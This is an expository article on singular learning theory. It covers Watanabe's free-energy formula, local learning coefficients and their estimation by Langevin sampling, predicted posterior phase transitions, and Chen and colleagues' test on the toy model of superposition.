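# Does Bayesian free energy predict which solution gradient descent finds?

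## What does a free-energy ranking measure, and how does it differ from training a network?

Singular learning theory studies Bayesian inference in statistical models where many different parameter settings make the same predictions, such as neural networks. Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators have developed it since the late 1990s, largely with tools from algebraic geometry. One of its main quantities is the free energy, which combines how well a group of solutions fits the data with how much room the group takes up in parameter space. Bayesian inference gives more probability to groups with lower free energy. More recently, researchers have used the theory to study what neural networks learn and in what order. But engineers mostly train networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which involves no Bayesian inference, and nobody has proved that SGD is also more likely to find solutions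 in groups with lower free energy.

The issue matters because a large network has a huge number of parameter settings that fit its training data perfectly, and these settings can give very different outputs on other inputs. Levine (2026) recalls in *Math for AI Safety* that large networks reach zero training error even on labels of pure noise, and that a two-layer network with only 2n + d parameters can fit any labelling of n points in d dimensions. Bayesian inference spreads probability over all the settings that fit the data, while SGD returns a single setting.

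### Loss, posterior and free energy

Write w for the full list of a network's parameters, and p(x | w) for the probability that the network with those parameters gives to a data point x. For n data points X₁, …, Xₙ, the training loss is the average negative log probability:

Lₙ(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(Xᵢ | w)

Cross-entropy and squared error, the two most common losses, both fit this form. The population loss L(w) is the same average taken over the distribution the data come from instead of one sample. The likelihood is the probability of the entire sample, which equals exp(−nLₙ(w)). Because the exponent includes the factor n, small differences in loss can change the likelihood greatly. With 10,000 data points, a parameter whose average loss is 0.001 higher has a likelihood about 22,000 times smaller.

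A Bayesian begins with a prior φ(w), a probability distribution over parameters that uses no data. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the total is 1, gives the posterior. The total before rescaling is the marginal likelihood, and the free energy is minus its logarithm:

Fₙ = −log ∫ φ(w) exp(−nLₙ(w)) dw

Taking the same integral over only one region U of parameter space gives that region's free energy, Fₙ(U). The posterior probability of U is exp(−Fₙ(U)) divided by exp(−Fₙ), so free energy ranks solutions by posterior probability. If one region's free energy is 3 lower than another's, it holds about 20 times as much posterior probability.

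*Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (Watanabe, 2022) shows that the expected loss of the Bayesian prediction on a new data point, after n points, equals the expected increase in free energy from n points to n + 1. Low free energy therefore also means that the model predicted the data well as they arrived, averaging over its parameters at each step.

SGD computes none of these integrals. It starts from some initial w, usually random, estimates the slope of the loss on a small random batch of the data, and takes a short step downhill:

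w(t+1) = w(t) − η ∇L_B(w(t))

Here B is the batch at step t, L_B is the loss on that batch, and η is the learning rate. After enough steps, the engineer stops and keeps the current w.

### Volume near a solution

A region can have high posterior probability because its parameters fit well, or because it contains many parameters that fit nearly as well. Let w₀ be a parameter with the lowest population loss, and let K(w) = L(w) − L(w₀) be the excess loss at w. Away from the optimum, the likelihood falls off roughly like exp(−nK(w)), so parameters with K well below 1/n keep almost all their weight and those with K well above 1/n lose almost all of it. The marginal likelihood is therefore roughly exp(−nLₙ(w₀)) times the prior volume of the set where K is at most 1/n. How it changes with n depends partly on how fast that volume shrinks as the tolerance 1/n decreases.

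Levine works through two small examples. The first has one parameter, w, between −1 and 1, with K = w². The set where K ≤ ε is the interval from −√ε to √ε. Its volume is its length, 2√ε, which scales as ε to the power 1/2. For an ordinary two-parameter bowl, K = a² + b², the set is a disc of area πε. The exponent is 1 because each ordinary parameter adds 1/2.

The second example is K = a²b² on the square where a and b both run from −1 to 1. K is zero whenever a = 0 or b = 0, so the best parameters form a cross along the two axes. The condition K ≤ ε is the same as |ab| ≤ √ε, and integrating over the region where it holds gives an area of 4√ε · (1 + ½ log(1/ε)). For small ε, this area scales as √ε · log(1/ε). The exponent of ε is 1/2, as if the model had only one parameter, but there is also a logarithmic factor.

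*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) gives a more degenerate case, K = a²b⁴, whose exponent is 1/4. On the same square, the share of parameters within a given tolerance is as follows.

| Excess loss K | Share with K ≤ 0.0001 | Share with K ≤ 0.000001 | Exponent λ | Multiplicity m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | 0.008% | 0.00008% | 1 | 1 |
| a²b² | 5.6% | 0.79% | 1/2 | 2 |
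| a²b⁴ | 19% | 6.2% | 1/4 | 1 |

All three have two parameters and a minimum of zero at the origin. The general law, for small ε, is

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log(1/ε))^(m−1)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient and m is the multiplicity. A smaller λ means that near-optimal parameters are more plentiful. In bits, λ is the extra information needed to pin down the parameters each time the tolerance halves.

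When K is complicated, the exponent is hard to see directly. In general, we find it by changing to coordinates u in which K is a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁) u₂^(2k₂) ⋯. The change of coordinates multiplies volumes by the absolute value of u₁^(h₁) u₂^(h₂) ⋯, up to a positive factor. A 1964 theorem of Heisuke Hironaka implies that such coordinates exist. Each coordinate gives a ratio (h + 1)/(2k). The smallest ratio is λ, and m is the number of coordinates that attain it together. The function a²b² already has the required form, and both its ratios are 1/2, so m = 2.

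*A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) does this for a neural network with three parameters and K = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. In one of the new coordinate patches, K becomes a²b⁴ times a positive factor, with volume factor |ab²|. The ratios are 2/2 for a and 3/4 for b, so λ = 3/4. A regular model with three parameters has λ = 3/2.

### Watanabe's formula

Setting ε = 1/n in the volume law and taking minus the logarithm produces λ log n − (m − 1) log log n. Watanabe's theorem makes the rough argument exact:

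Fₙ = nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1)

The first term measures fit and grows in proportion to n. The second penalizes complexity and grows much more slowly, in proportion to log n. With a million data points, log n is about 13.8, so increasing λ by 1 raises the free energy by about 13.8. The O(1) term is random and stays bounded as n grows, but it does not go to zero.

A model is regular if different parameters always give different predictions and the loss curves upward in every direction around its single minimum. In a regular model with d parameters, λ = d/2 and m = 1. The posterior concentrates in a ball of radius about 1/√n, whose volume is of order n^(−d/2), and the formula reduces to the Bayesian information criterion. λ also determines the expected excess loss of the Bayesian forecast on new data, which is about λ/n.

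Lau and colleagues apply the formula to a small ball around one local minimum and call the resulting exponent the local learning coefficient. This requires the minimum to be at least as degenerate as any equally good point nearby. Each region of parameter space then has its own fit and its own λ, so we can compare two competing solutions at any sample size.

The theorem requires that the data points be independent draws from one source, that the parameter space be bounded, and that the log probabilities be analytic functions of the parameters (equal to their own power series near each point). Networks built from ReLU units, which compute max(0, x), are only piecewise analytic because their outputs have kinks. According to *The Loss Kernel* (2025), researchers in this area usually assume at least piecewise analyticity.

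Another condition limits variance. If a parameter is almost as good as the best one on average, the difference between them must not vary widely from one data point to the next. This condition holds if the model can represent the true distribution exactly or is regular. Otherwise it can fail, and Watanabe writes in his 2022 review that the free energy then behaves differently. A network trained on real text or photographs probably meets neither requirement, and Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the variance condition is for real data.

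The choice of prior matters less, because any smooth prior that is positive near the solution gives the same λ. Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice meant to be neutral about how the parameters are labelled, is an exception. It is zero at singular points, and under it λ is never below d/2. The Bayesian preference for degenerate solutions therefore assumes a prior that gives those solutions some weight.

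### Why neural networks are singular

A model that is not regular is singular. ReLU networks are singular if only because scaling up the weights into a unit and scaling down the weights out of it by the same factor leaves the network's function unchanged. This freedom exists at nearly every parameter setting, so it cannot favour one solution over another. In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, a podcast interview, the mathematician Daniel Murfet calls such symmetries boring. He is interested in the theory because different kinds of solution have different kinds and amounts of degeneracy. Levine gives an example of such a difference. If one column of a weight matrix is zero, the corresponding hidden unit has no effect on the network's output, so the weights feeding that unit can take any value. Solutions that use every unit lack this freedom.

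In mild cases λ can still be found by counting directions. If the excess loss near a solution looks like a sum of eight squares in ten variables, two directions are free and λ is 8/2 = 4. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) uses this kind of count for several solutions of a small autoencoder. Counting can fail, as in the a²b² example. At the centre of the cross, the parameters can move along either axis without raising the loss, but not along both at once, and no number of free directions describes that.

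An older approach compares minima by their curvature. It approximates the posterior by a Gaussian around each minimum, which puts the logarithm of the determinant of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss) into the free energy. At a degenerate minimum, some curvatures are zero, so the determinant is zero and its logarithm is undefined. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* that the Gaussian approximation is not appropriate for neural networks.

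People in this field often call a solution with small λ "simple", which can mislead, because a small λ guarantees only that the solution is easy to express for a particular model with a particular parameterisation. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one parameter w between 0 and 1 that computes w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The identity function is simpler in the everyday sense, but it has λ = 1/2, while the lookup table has λ = 1/16 because w can move some way from zero before w⁸ becomes noticeable. The posterior therefore puts more weight on the lookup table. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that the example is contrived, and they conjecture that λ lies closer to the everyday notion of simplicity in real networks.

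### Estimating λ at a trained network

Exact values of λ are known for only a few families of models. For other models, researchers estimate it, usually with the method of Lau and colleagues. The method starts at the trained parameter ŵ, samples parameters near it, and measures how much the loss rises on average.

The control comes from a tempered posterior, in which the likelihood appears to a power β. With β below 1 the distribution is flatter than the ordinary posterior. Suppose the volume near ŵ follows the law ε^λ. If each parameter gets weight exp(−nβK), then the average of K works out to λ/(nβ), so multiplying the average rise in loss by nβ recovers λ. The one-parameter bowl K = w² confirms it: the weights form a Gaussian with variance 1/(2nβ), the average of w² is that variance, and the product is 1/2. The estimator is therefore

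λ̂ = nβ · [average of Lₙ(w) near ŵ − Lₙ(ŵ)], with β = 1/log n

With a million data points, nβ is about 72,000, so an average rise of 0.001 in the loss gives an estimate of about 72. The value of β comes from Watanabe, who proved that at this temperature the average of nLₙ agrees with the free energy in its two leading terms. A flatter distribution also reduces the influence of chance features of the particular sample.

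To draw parameters from the tempered posterior, Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), or Langevin sampling for short. Each step has three parts: a gradient step on a random batch, a weak pull back toward ŵ, and a dose of Gaussian noise. With step size s and pull strength γ, the update is

Δw = (s/2) · [−nβ ∇L_B(w) + γ(ŵ − w)] + Gaussian noise of variance s

They discard the early part of the run, while the loss is still climbing to its typical level, and average over the rest.

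Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, which are stacks of matrices with no nonlinearity between them. Miki Aoyagi had already derived exact learning coefficients for these networks. They generated between 54 and 100 random networks at each of six sizes, from about 1,000 to 100 million parameters, and the estimates followed the exact values closely. The estimates were still close when ŵ was a minimum found by SGD, as it has to be in practice.

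This is good evidence that the method works on linear networks. For an image classifier or a language model, there is no exact value to check the estimate against, and Lau and colleagues recommend comparing estimates between similar models rather than trusting any single number. If the sampler's steps are too small or the run is too short, it never reaches equilibrium and the estimate is too low. Steps that are too large make the estimate too high or crash the run. The estimate can even be negative if the sampler finds parameters better than ŵ. The method also uses a pull toward ŵ in place of a hard boundary around the region, and the claim that the two give the same λ is a conjecture. Sampling is slow too, and *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) puts the time to equilibrium at many passes through the data.

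### Sample size and training steps

Langevin sampling and SGD have almost the same update rules, but Langevin sampling adds noise whose size matches the step. Over a long run, it therefore visits each region in proportion to its probability, regardless of where it started. SGD isn't guaranteed to do this. Levine cites work by Khan and Rue that derives SGD, along with many other optimisers, as an approximation to a single Bayesian update rule. This connects the algorithms, but it doesn't show that SGD ends up in each region with the probability the posterior assigns to it. The estimator doesn't show this either, because it begins at a solution SGD has already reached. It measures how degenerate that solution is but doesn't explain why SGD reached it.

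The posterior depends only on the model, the prior and the data. It has no starting point, and the order of the data doesn't affect it. As the sample size n grows, most of the probability can shift from one region of parameters to a distant one without the parameters in between ever holding much of it. In SGD, the parameters change with the training step t, and their path depends on the starting point, learning rate, batch size and sequence of batches. To get from one region to another, a run must pass through whatever lies between them.

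Some of these settings affect where SGD ends up. When Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 dataset, runs with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum had lower estimated λ and better test accuracy, although the training loss reached zero in most runs. This is consistent with the Bayesian picture, since noisier training went with more degenerate solutions. But the posterior has no learning rate, so the free-energy ranking alone cannot explain why the runs differed.

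Researchers who use the theory acknowledge that its link to training is unproven. In his AXRP interview, Murfet says that "learning process" means seeing more data in Bayesian statistics and taking more training steps in deep learning, and that no rigorous argument yet leads from the first to the second. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) describes the idea that SGD finds the solutions the posterior favours as a hypothesis with some theoretical and empirical support.

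The analogy is most natural when every batch contains fresh data, because the number of examples seen then rises with the number of steps. Many experiments instead make repeated passes over one fixed dataset, so n and the free energy of every region stay constant throughout training. If the network switches from one kind of solution to another during such a run, a change in the ranking cannot be the cause.

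## How does free energy predict when posterior mass moves from one solution to another?

The free-energy ranking of two solutions can reverse as the dataset grows. The loss term in Watanabe's formula grows faster with the sample size n than the complexity term does, so a simple solution with a poor fit can rank first on a small dataset and second on a larger one. Given the loss and λ of each solution, one can estimate the sample size at which the ranking reverses.

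### Phases within one model

The calculation starts by dividing the parameter space into phases, each a region around one kind of solution. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* requires the lowest-loss point of each phase to lie inside the region, not on its edge, and Watanabe's conditions to hold in each region separately. Within these limits, researchers choose the regions. A poor choice can mislead because the formula describes a region by its lowest-loss point. If the region also contains a simpler solution with a higher loss, most of the region's posterior mass may lie around the simpler solution when n is small.

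Each phase α has a local free energy:

Fₙ(α) ≈ nL_α + λ_α log n + c_α

Here L_α is the loss at the phase's best point and λ_α is the local learning coefficient there. The last term, c_α, contains all the terms that grow more slowly than log n, including the effect of the prior. It still depends on n through the multiplicity term, which contains log log n, but log log n rises only from 1.9 to 2.6 between a thousand and a million data points.

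The free energy of the whole model follows from those of its phases:

Fₙ = −log Σ exp(−Fₙ(α))

The phase with the lowest free energy dominates this sum. If there are only two phases and their free energies differ by 5, the total free energy is within 0.01 of the lower one. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes the contributions of all other phases as exponentially suppressed. At most sample sizes, one phase therefore holds nearly all the posterior mass.

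Researchers call this internal model selection. Statisticians have long used the marginal likelihood to choose between separate models, and here the choice is between regions of a single model. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes Bayesian learning in general as selection between internal models as n increases.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) splits the free energy into the average of nLₙ under the posterior and the divergence of the posterior from the prior. The complexity term comes from the divergence, which measures how far the data have moved the posterior from the prior. The divergence grows with n, but more slowly in a phase with a small λ.

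### The critical sample size

The posterior probability of a phase is proportional to exp(−Fₙ(α)). For two phases A and B, write ΔL = L_B − L_A, and define Δλ and Δc in the same way. The log-odds of B against A are then

log [p(B)/p(A)] = Fₙ(A) − Fₙ(B) = −(nΔL + Δλ log n + Δc)

The two phases are equally probable when

nΔL + Δλ log n + Δc = 0

The n that solves this equation is the critical sample size. If the constants of the two phases are equal, so that Δc = 0, the equation becomes

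n / log n = −Δλ/ΔL

Suppose B has the lower loss, so ΔL is negative. The left side is positive for every n above 1, so Δλ must also be positive, which means B can overtake A only if B is more complex. If B had both the lower loss and the lower λ, it would rank above A at every sample size. So when constants don't affect the ranking, more data moves posterior mass from simpler solutions with higher loss to more complex solutions with lower loss.

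The function n/log n increases for all n above e, about 2.7. A larger gap in complexity or a smaller gap in loss therefore means a later swap. (The equation also has a solution below e, but nobody expects an asymptotic formula to work with two data points.)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that phase A has L = 0.10 and λ = 4, and phase B has L = 0.08 and λ = 6. The phases have equal free energy when n/log n = −Δλ/ΔL = 100, which happens near n = 647. The posterior odds of B to A are exp(0.02n)/n².

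| n | B's advantage in fit, 0.02n | B's complexity penalty, 2 log n | Odds of B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 9.2 | 0.0007 |
| 500 | 10.0 | 12.4 | 0.09 |
| 647 | 12.9 | 12.9 | 1 |
| 800 | 16.0 | 13.4 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 20.0 | 13.8 | 485 |

Between 500 and 800 data points, the odds change from about 11 to 1 in favour of A to 14 to 1 in favour of B. In that range, both phases have substantial probability, and any posterior average, such as the model's prediction for a new input, is a weighted mixture of the averages in A and B. The change is gradual, but it happens over a small range of n compared with the range where one phase is clearly more probable.

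If both phases have the same loss and their λ values still differ by 2, the exponential factor disappears and the odds in favour of A are n², or a million to one at n = 1,000. A remains favoured however much data arrives. Free energy therefore strongly favours the solution with the lower λ when two solutions fit the data equally well, even if they disagree on other inputs.

A model usually has more than two phases, which can be ranked by free energy. Chen and colleagues call a swap in rank between any two phases a local transition, and a swap that changes the top-ranked phase a global transition. Two phases can swap ranks while a third holds almost all the posterior mass, so a predicted transition may not visibly change the posterior.

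### Several transitions in a row

If the posterior moves from A to B and later from B to C, the second critical sample size is larger than the first. Since n/log n increases with n, the ratio of added complexity λ to reduced loss is also larger for the second move. Each successive transition therefore reduces the loss by less per unit of added λ.

In the example, the move from A to B lowers the loss by 0.01 per unit of λ. If a third phase, C, has L = 0.075 and λ = 7, the move from B to C lowers the loss by a further 0.005 for one more unit of λ. C overtakes B near n = 1,457, so each phase has the lowest free energy over some range of n. If C instead had a loss of 0.05, the move from B to C would lower the loss by 0.03 per unit of λ. C would then overtake B near n = 171 and A near n = 352, before B could overtake A, so B would never have the lowest free energy.

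Researchers can check this rule without knowing n. If a sequence of solutions has losses and λ values that break the rule, the leading terms of the formula cannot produce that sequence as n grows. Chen and colleagues assume equal constants when they derive the rule, so a large enough difference in constants could create an exception.

### When the true distribution changes

Posterior mass can also move at fixed n if the distribution that generates the data changes. In *Singular Learning Theory (SLT)*, Carroll describes an October 2021 master's thesis that examined this in small ReLU networks. Carroll drew inputs evenly from a square, used a standard normal prior on the parameters, and sampled the posterior separately for each version of the true function, with four runs of 20,000 samples.

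In one experiment, the model and the true function were both networks with two hidden units. Carroll rotated the true network's two weight vectors toward each other until they coincided at an angle setting of 90°. At smaller angles, a perfect fit needs both units, but at 90° a single unit with doubled weights computes the same function and the other can be switched off. The model had two phases, one with both units active and the other with only one.

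The posterior shifted to the one-unit phase at about 72°, where one unit could not yet fit the function exactly. By 90° the two-unit phase held almost no mass. The crossing equation explains why the shift came early. With n fixed, the complexity term Δλ log n stays about the same, while the extra loss from using only one unit falls to zero as the angle approaches 90°. The one-unit phase has lower free energy once n times the extra loss drops below the complexity term, which happens before the extra loss reaches zero. More data would move the shift closer to 90°.

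The usual definition of λ does not apply to ReLU networks because they are not analytic. Carroll instead used Watanabe's bound, which is half the number of parameters in the smallest network that can compute the true function. When the vectors coincide, this parameter count falls from nine to five, so the bound falls from 4.5 to 2.5. Carroll also inferred the transition from where the samples fell, because estimating free energy directly was too difficult. A prior centred on zero may have favoured the one-unit phase. The result held under a wider prior, although sampling was less reliable with that prior.

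In a transition caused by increasing n, each solution's loss stays the same, but the posterior gives more weight to differences in loss, so mass moves toward more complex solutions. In Carroll's experiment, by contrast, the losses changed and mass moved toward the simpler solution. Both are first-order transitions, a term from physics for changes like the boiling of water, in which two distinct phases exist before and after the change but swap places when ranked by free energy.

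Carroll also found a second-order transition, in which a phase disappears. The true function had three hidden units with weight vectors pointing in evenly spaced directions. When the vectors have equal length, they sum to zero, and a network with all three reversed can compute the same function. Carroll then lengthened one vector, so the reversed arrangement could no longer fit the function exactly. At about twice the original length, none of the posterior samples came from the reversed phase.

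The reversed arrangement never ranked first, even at equal lengths, where it fitted the data as well as the original. Carroll suspected that the two arrangements had the same λ and differed only in the lower-order terms of the free energy, in which case those terms alone determined the ranking.

### Constants and chance at finite n

Watanabe's asymptotic formula describes what happens as n goes to infinity, when the constants become negligible beside λ log n. But a critical sample size is finite, and at that size the difference in loss between the two phases cancels the difference in complexity, so the constants can matter.

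In the invented example, raising B's constant by 3 moves the crossing from 647 to 821, and lowering it by 3 moves the crossing to 464. In Chen and colleagues' small autoencoder, one kind of solution arranges its features in a square and another in a pentagon. One predicted swap from square to pentagon falls at n = 327 without the constants and at n = 380 with them.

The constants in that calculation come from the prior. Under a standard normal prior, the probability density at a solution falls as its weights get larger, which adds half the squared length of the parameter vector to the free energy. The pentagon has larger weights than the square, so its constant is about 1.6 higher. With a prior twice as wide, the difference would be a quarter of that and the predicted swap would come at about 340, even though both λ values would stay the same.

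Chen and colleagues assume that the prior supplies most of the constant, and acknowledge that the constant and lower-order terms are not well understood. They trust predicted swaps more at large n than at small n, where a slight change in λ or the constants can move the crossing a long way or remove it.

The swap point also depends on which data happen to be sampled, because the formula contains the training loss Lₙ, whereas the crossing calculation usually substitutes the population loss L. Suppose that in the invented example the difference between the two solutions' log probabilities has a standard deviation of 0.2 across data points. At n = 647, the total difference in fit then has an expected value of 13 and a standard deviation of about 5 across datasets. The swap could therefore occur hundreds of data points later in one sample than in another from the same source.

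Mathematicians have begun to work on the finite-sample problem. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) points out that the remainder in Watanabe's formula is bounded, but that the formula gives no explicit limit on its size at a given n. The paper develops a version of the theory that does not require n to go to infinity.

The lower-order terms can also produce transitions that the leading terms rule out. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later begins to get new examples right. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, describe this as a move from a memorising solution to a simpler one with equal loss. With ΔL = 0 and Δc = 0, the simpler solution has the lower free energy at every n, so no transition occurs. If its constant is higher,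 however, it has the higher free energy until log n = Δc/|Δλ| and the lower free energy after that. If the constant is higher by 10 and λ is lower by 2, the switch comes at n = 148. Carroll and colleagues note that the framework can describe such transitions, but predicting one requires knowing the constants.

### Vaintrob's objection

In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob argues that the formula fails to describe even Bayesian learning in realistic networks. He accepts that the theorem is true for any fixed network once n is large enough, but objects that n may need to be exponential in the number of parameters, which is larger than any dataset.

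Part of the argument is that degeneracy is fragile. In the earlier example K = a²b², the best parameters form a cross and λ = 1/2. Adding a tiny bowl-shaped term, 0.000001 · (a² + b²), makes the origin the only minimum. The loss curves upward in every direction there, so λ is 1. Such small imperfections arise whenever a network can only approximate the function it is learning. Vaintrob concludes that the true limiting λ of a realistic network is usually close to that of a regular model, apart from the effect of symmetries built into the architecture.

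The same example suggests a limit to the objection. When n is well below a million, the added bowl barely changes the posterior, and the exponent 1/2 still describes how the volume shrinks. A λ that is wrong as n goes to infinity can therefore be useful over the range of n that matters, provided the imperfections are negligible in that range and clearly smaller than the features of the loss that the formula takes into account.

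Vaintrob doubts that real networks have such a gap. One of his examples is writing a matrix as a product of two smaller ones. The formula gives a distinctive answer if some of the matrix's singular values, which measure its strength in different directions, are exactly zero and the rest are well above zero. In trained networks, the singular values tend to fall off gradually, following a power law. Vaintrob reports, without showing most of the calculation, that treating the small ones as zero then gives the wrong growth rate for the free energy, wherever one puts the cutoff.

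His other example is modular addition, adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed prime P. He cites an analysis that uses mean-field theory, a method from physics that replaces interactions among many units with their average effect. He describes a large network in which each hidden unit draws its weights at random from the same distribution, and the outputs are approximately correct because many random contributions average out. The leading term of the free energy is then a sum over units. Its coefficient is a numerical integral, whereas λ in Watanabe's theory is always a rational number. No small neighbourhood of a single degenerate solution contains most of the posterior mass.

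The analysis appears to come from *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023), which studies networks at equilibrium under Langevin dynamics, where the distribution of the weights matches a Bayesian posterior. The paper finds a first-order transition as the noise level falls. The distribution of a unit's weights changes from a single peak at zero to a mixture, in which some units stay near zero and others take on the periodic patterns that solve the task. With P = 401 and 1,000 hidden units, the mixture begins at a noise level of about 0.227. Below about 0.175, almost all units have taken on the periodic patterns.

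In this mixture, a single network contains both kinds of unit. The two-phase calculation instead describes a posterior divided between networks of type A and networks of type B. So the work of Rubin and colleagues supports Vaintrob's claim that a posterior can change abruptly without a trade between two separate solutions with different λ.

The paper by Rubin and colleagues supports Vaintrob's claim about the formula less directly. Vaintrob made the comparison with Watanabe's formula himself. He also writes that experiments confirm the mean-field prediction for modular addition, but Rubin and colleagues ran their own Langevin experiments on a different task, learning a cubic polynomial. With 200 networks, they found good agreement with the theory as the networks grew. For modular addition, they solved their equations numerically and found the results consistent with another researcher's earlier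 experiments. In that calculation, they used every possible pair of numbers as data and varied the noise instead of n, so it does not test a predicted critical sample size.

One reply is that the theory should use the loss as it appears at a given n, with negligible details smoothed away. In a comment on another of Vaintrob's posts, *learning zero and what slt gets wrong about it*, a reader points him to work by Zhongtian Chen and Daniel Murfet on an effective loss function of this kind and on how estimates of λ depend on it. This could resolve examples like the cross with a tiny bowl. It would not obviously help with modular addition, where the difficulty is the number of units. Vaintrob hopes that singularities in some smaller set of variables, different from the weights, may govern learning.

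Chen and colleagues acknowledge the tension in using an asymptotic formula at finite n, and say that theory alone may not settle whether the formula is valid for a given system. They tested it by sampling the posterior of an autoencoder with 18 parameters, and the posterior shifted from pentagons to hexagons close to the predicted sample size. Vaintrob's objection is weakest in a case like this, with so few parameters and hundreds of data points.

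## Do the predicted shifts appear when the posterior is actually sampled?

The most direct test of the crossing formula uses the 18-parameter autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. In 2023, Chen and colleagues calculated that the posterior should move from a pentagon solution to a hexagon solution at 601 data points. When they sampled the posterior, the move came between 600 and 700. This is close agreement, although the calculation leaves out some constants and a question about a factor of two is unresolved.

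### The toy model of superposition

Researchers at Anthropic introduced the model in 2022 to study superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Chen and colleagues gave it six features and two hidden dimensions. The network computes

f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x is a list of six numbers, W is a matrix with two rows and six columns, and b is a list of six biases. W reduces the six numbers to two, Wᵀ expands them back to six, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. We can draw the columns of W as six arrows in a plane, one for each feature.

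Each data point has exactly one active feature, which is equally likely to be any of the six and has a random strength between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared difference between input and output, summed over the six features and averaged over the data.

When feature i is active at strength μ, output j is ReLU(μ Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ). Features whose arrows point in similar directions interfere, because activating one also produces some output for the other. A negative bias removes both weak interference and weak signals. In the best hexagon, each arrow has length 1.32 and each bias is −0.618. A feature at full strength then comes out as 1.13, its two neighbours wrongly come out as 0.25, and the other three stay at zero. A feature with strength below 0.35 produces no output.

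### Why polygons are critical points

A critical point is a setting of the parameters where the slope of the loss is zero in every direction. In this model, many critical points are k-gons, in which the tips of the arrows form a regular polygon with k corners.

Symmetry explains why. If we turn the hexagon by 60° and relabel the features to match, we get the same hexagon back. The six features are interchangeable in the data, so relabelling them doesn't change the loss. So if lengthening one arrow lowered the loss, lengthening any other would lower it equally. By mirror symmetry, moving a corner slightly to one side changes the loss as much as moving it to the other, so the slope in that direction is zero. The only slopes left are for changing all the lengths together or all the biases together, and both are zero at the right length and bias.

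A pentagon uses five arrows this way and doesn't represent the sixth feature. If the sixth arrow is short and its bias is negative enough, the sixth output is always zero and the sixth arrow doesn't affect the others. Small changes to that arrow or its bias then have no effect on the loss.

In a variant called the 5⁺-gon, the sixth arrow has length zero and the sixth bias is positive, so the network outputs the same value for the sixth feature on every input. The best constant output is the feature's average value, 1/12, since the feature is active one time in six with an average strength of 1/2.

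Chen and colleagues catalogued 18 families of critical points for six features, including many variants of the square, but they don't claim that the list is complete. The table below shows the three families that matter most for the predicted shift. Its last column is half the squared length of the parameter vector, which is the prior's contribution to the constant term in the free energy.

| Solution | λ | Loss L | Prior constant |
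|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.06874 | 3.62417 |
| 5⁺-gon | 8.5 | 0.06180 | 3.62764 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.04819 | 6.37767 |

Most of the pentagon's loss comes from always outputting zero for the missing feature, which adds 1/18, or about 0.056. The constant guess in the 5⁺-gon removes only 0.007 of this. The hexagon reconstructs the other five features less accurately than the pentagon does, but representing the sixth lowers the loss by more than those errors raise it.

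For these solutions, λ is half the number of constrained directions. The model has 18 parameters (12 weights and 6 biases). Rotating all the arrows together never changes the output, so the hexagon has one free direction and 17 constrained ones, which gives λ = 17/2 = 8.5. The pentagon has three more free directions, which are the two coordinates of the sixth arrow and its bias. This leaves 14 constrained directions, so λ = 7. Going from a pentagon to a hexagon fixes those three parameters and adds 3/2 to λ. The 5⁺-gon also fixes them, but at different values, so its λ is also 8.5.

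### The predicted crossing at 601

For the move from pentagon to hexagon, the differences are:

- ΔL = 0.04819 − 0.06874 = −0.02055
- Δλ = 8.5 − 7 = 1.5
- Δc = 6.37767 − 3.62417 = 2.7535

The two phases have equal free energy when

−0.02055n + 1.5 log n + 2.7535 = 0

and the closest whole number is n = 601. The formula puts the odds at about 6 to 1 in favour of the pentagon at n = 500 and about 6 to 1 in favour of the hexagon at n = 700. By n = 1,000, the hexagon is ahead by about 1,700 to 1.

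All three terms affect where the crossing comes. It would come at about 445 without the constant, and at about 134 without the complexity term.

The formula also predicts that the 5⁺-gon never has the most posterior mass. It fits only slightly better than the pentagon, so it would need about 1,600 data points to overtake the pentagon, and by then the hexagon has far more mass than either.

### Sampling the posterior

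Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior with the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), a Markov chain Monte Carlo method. Like Langevin sampling, it visits each region in proportion to that region's posterior probability if the run is long enough. NUTS moves the parameters like a ball that rolls over a landscape with random kicks, and it ends each roll when the path starts to double back. These runs needed to reach the different phases and move between them, whereas the Langevin estimates of λ stay close to one trained network.

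The prior was a standard normal distribution on all 18 parameters. For each n, Chen and colleagues generated 10 datasets and ran six chains on each, all from random starting points. They discarded the first 500 steps of each chain and kept every tenth of the next 5,000, which gave 3,000 samples per dataset.

They then sorted the samples by the number of corners in the convex hull of the arrows and the number of positive biases. The convex hull is the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around the arrows' tips. For example, a sample with five corners and no positive biases counted as a pentagon.

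The clearest change in the resulting proportions was from pentagons to hexagons between n = 600 and n = 700. The 5⁺-gons were present before and after this change, but at much lower probability, as the formula predicts.

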